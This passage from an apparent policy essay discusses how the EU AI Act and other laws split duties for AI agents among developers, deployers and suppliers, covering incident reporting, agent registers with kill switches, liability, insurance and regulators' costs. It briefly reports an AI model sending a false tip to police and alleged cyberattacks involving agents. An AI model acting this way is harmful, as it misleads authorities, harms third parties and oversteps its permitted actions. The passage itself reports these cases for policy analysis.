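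Developers also do most of the assessing themselves. The AI Act usually requires no official approval before a system goes on sale, and the code of practice lets developers choose the measures they consider appropriate as long as they justify them. The audits in Illinois should help, but even a perfect audit of the developer would not show how 12,000 customers had set up their agents. This is a good reason to add other rules, but not to drop the ones for developers, since no customer could do the developer's part.

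### The case for rules on deployers

A hospital knows which patients its AI system is used on, and a bank knows which payments would be unusual. Some faults appear only there, as with the sepsis tool that looked accurate until hospitals used it. Medical and financial regulators already know what normal practice looks like and can compare hospitals or banks with each other. They can also make wider use conditional on results, as Utah does in its acne pilot. Such rules fit Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience over nonproliferation.

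The AI Act places few duties on deployers, even for high-risk systems. They have to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and suspend its use if serious risks appear. Employers also have to tell workers that they will be subject to such a system, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The German engineering association VDE adds that public services have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, and that banks and insurers have to do so for certain decisions. But Gardhouse and colleagues find that while providers have to design oversight measures or specify them for deployers, deployers have no clear duty to put complex measures into practice.

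Some of the duties also suit agents badly. The Act requires a high-risk system to have a stop button or similar control that halts it in a safe state. If an agent has changed a supplier's bank details but not yet told the accounts department, stopping it may leave the records in a worse state than letting it finish. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an automatic shutdown only works if someone has foreseen the events that should trigger it, and that some actions can't be rolled back.

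It can be hard to tell whether the high-risk rules apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. An agent that trains employees might or might not count as education. One that reads leases might come close to evaluating evidence for a court once a dispute begins. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. That gives providers a clearer rule, but it encourages them to exclude such uses on paper and leave customers to face the consequences.

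Deployers can reply that they lack the information and the power to do much more. Suppose one of the 12,000 firms pays the wrong supplier. The firm sees the payment, and the start-up knows how the model tends to fail. A third company, which runs the payment software, changed a form the day before. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", because nobody has all the information or full responsibility. The payment software company may fall outside the Act's main categories, since it provides neither the model nor the AI system. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that American software companies have sometimes made users responsible for risks they had no practical control over.

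It seems best to give each duty to whoever can carry it out. In this example, the firm could have capped payments, the start-up could have published the model's known faults, and the software company could have announced the change to its form. A law that made only the firm responsible would lead to the cap but not the other two measures. Making only the start-up responsible would lead to a better model, but customers could still run it without a payment limit.

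### Reporting what goes wrong

Incident reporting is tied more closely to use than testing before release is, because it covers what actually happens. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents* gives the deadline as 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. Deployers have to tell the provider immediately, which means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). In sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as finance and medical devices, the AI Act requires a report only for breaches of fundamental rights.

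Published accounts give different start dates for this reporting duty. *Article 73*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2 August 2026, while Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 for the eight areas of use and August 2028 for products. The dates differ because the European Union's amending regulation postponed the sections that define high-risk systems but did not change the article on reporting. The duty formally applies already, but it appears to cover no systems until the definition takes effect.

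Even then, the reporting duty will not cover many small harms. A serious incident has to involve death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. If each of the start-up's 12,000 customers lost $300 a month to a wrong payment, the losses would total $43.2 million a year, but no single loss would count as serious. The agents would not be high-risk either, so nobody would have to report the losses.

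One remedy would be to require suppliers above a certain reach, such as 10,000 business customers, to publish how many tasks their agents carried out, how many errors are known and the total losses. Nobody would have to predict which uses are dangerous, and the reports would provide the number of uses, which incident databases lack. Suppliers could count tasks automatically but would depend on customers to report losses.

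A deadline that starts when someone notices the incident also gives companies little reason to look. Anthropic found its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police 72 days after the model sent it, and published its account 11 days later. If the 15-day rule had covered the case, Anthropic would have met it. A law could instead require companies to check a random sample of records regularly.

Gardhouse and colleagues expect the cause of a reported harm to be difficult to find with agents, because the harm may come from a combination of model, tools and settings that belong to different companies. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate but does not specifically require them to report the results, so other firms with the same set-up might never learn what went wrong.

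The AI Act also requires providers to monitor systems after they go on sale. The original text let the Commission impose a standard monitoring plan. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027, so that providers can fit their plans to their own organisations. Regulators may therefore find it harder to compare providers' results.

### Registers of agents

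A regulator can't inspect deployments it doesn't know about. The EU's database will list high-risk systems, and public authorities will have to register their use of them. Use by private firms usually won't appear, so one entry could represent ten deployments or 10,000. New York has also opened a register, but it lists large developers.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering the agents themselves. Each agent would be linked to an identified person or company legally responsible for it, and software would check the agent's legal authority whenever it acted. Revoking that authority would work as a legal "kill switch". Existing technical standards can confirm that an agent has permission to use a program, but not who is legally responsible for it. If an unknown agent placed a false order, the victim could use the register to find out whom to sue.

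A register of agents is difficult to design because someone must decide what counts as one agent. If an office has 400 agents and each starts ten short-lived subagents a day, a complete register would need 4,000 new entries daily for that office alone. Registering each deployment once, with its owner, its purpose and the most it is allowed to do, would be more practical. Criminals would presumably not register. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and testing it in practice as an open question.

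### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, so legislators don't have to predict which uses will go wrong. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect firms that use unchecked work to pass the losses on to others, and liability can make the firms bear those losses themselves.

Existing law covers some deployers. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In the same year, an American court allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Suppliers as well as deployers may therefore be liable for harm. People in the EU can't sue under the AI Act itself, but they can sue under other laws.

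Developers may also be liable for models that no customer uses. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the one on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing very capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If California wins, developers will have a stronger reason to supervise internal models, even if the AI Act exempts those models. But a court can rule only after harm has occurred, which would be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

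Small firms may also cause more harm than they can pay for. Suppose a firm's agents have a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million in damage, an expected harm of $200,000. If the firm has only $1 million, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $10,000. Society would gain from a $50,000 safeguard that removes the danger, but the firm would lose money by buying it.

Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer that had to cover the full $20 million would charge at least $200,000 a year without the safeguard and much less with it, so the firm would save money by installing it. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect, as Hartford Steam Boiler did. But an insurer might refuse to cover failures that hit every user of one model at once, or cap its payments and leave the largest losses with the victims.

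Some lawyers go further and discuss *strict liability*, under which a deployer would pay even if it had taken reasonable care. Victims would then not have to prove what went wrong inside an agent. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could stop companies from using agents at all if there is no practical way to manage and insure the exposure. It could also make the wrong company pay, since a careful deployer would be liable for a fault that only the developer could fix, unless it could recover the money from the developer.

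### What the rules cost

Paperwork takes up a larger share of working time at small firms because much of it takes the same number of hours whatever a firm's size. A duty that takes 40 hours a year uses 0.4% of working time at a firm with five employees, but 0.0004% at one with 5,000. The start-up's 12,000 customers would together spend 480,000 hours a year on it, equivalent to about 240 full-time jobs. If the start-up prepared a standard file that cut each customer's work to five hours, the total would fall to 60,000 hours plus the time spent preparing the file.

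The EU has already reduced some of these costs. The Omnibus weakened the duty on staff knowledge, partly because the old one burdened smaller companies, and it lets all small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems use a simpler form of quality management. This makes sense for a company with few customers, but the start-up, whose agents work in 12,000 firms, might also qualify, depending on its staff numbers and finances. A provider's number of customers would be a better guide than company size to how much paperwork it should do.

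Regulators are short of people too. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff across all its tasks in late 2025, while the independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 200 people to implement the Act. METR alone has 30, and it focuses on a much narrower set of risks. Pay is part of the problem. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies.

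The division of work also causes delay. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most systems that a company builds on its own model, while national authorities supervise most other systems and deployers. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system that the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. A supplier that updates its model six times a year could release two new versions in that time.

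Germany's draft law would give its national authority 100 full-time staff. If each of them inspected one deployer a week for 45 working weeks a year, they could inspect 4,500 firms annually, and the start-up's 12,000 customers would take them two years and eight months. They could instead inspect a random 300 customers in three weeks. If they found no violations, they could conclude from the 3/n rule that probably no more than about 1% of the firms were breaking the rules, but that 1% could include the firms with the most dangerous set-ups.
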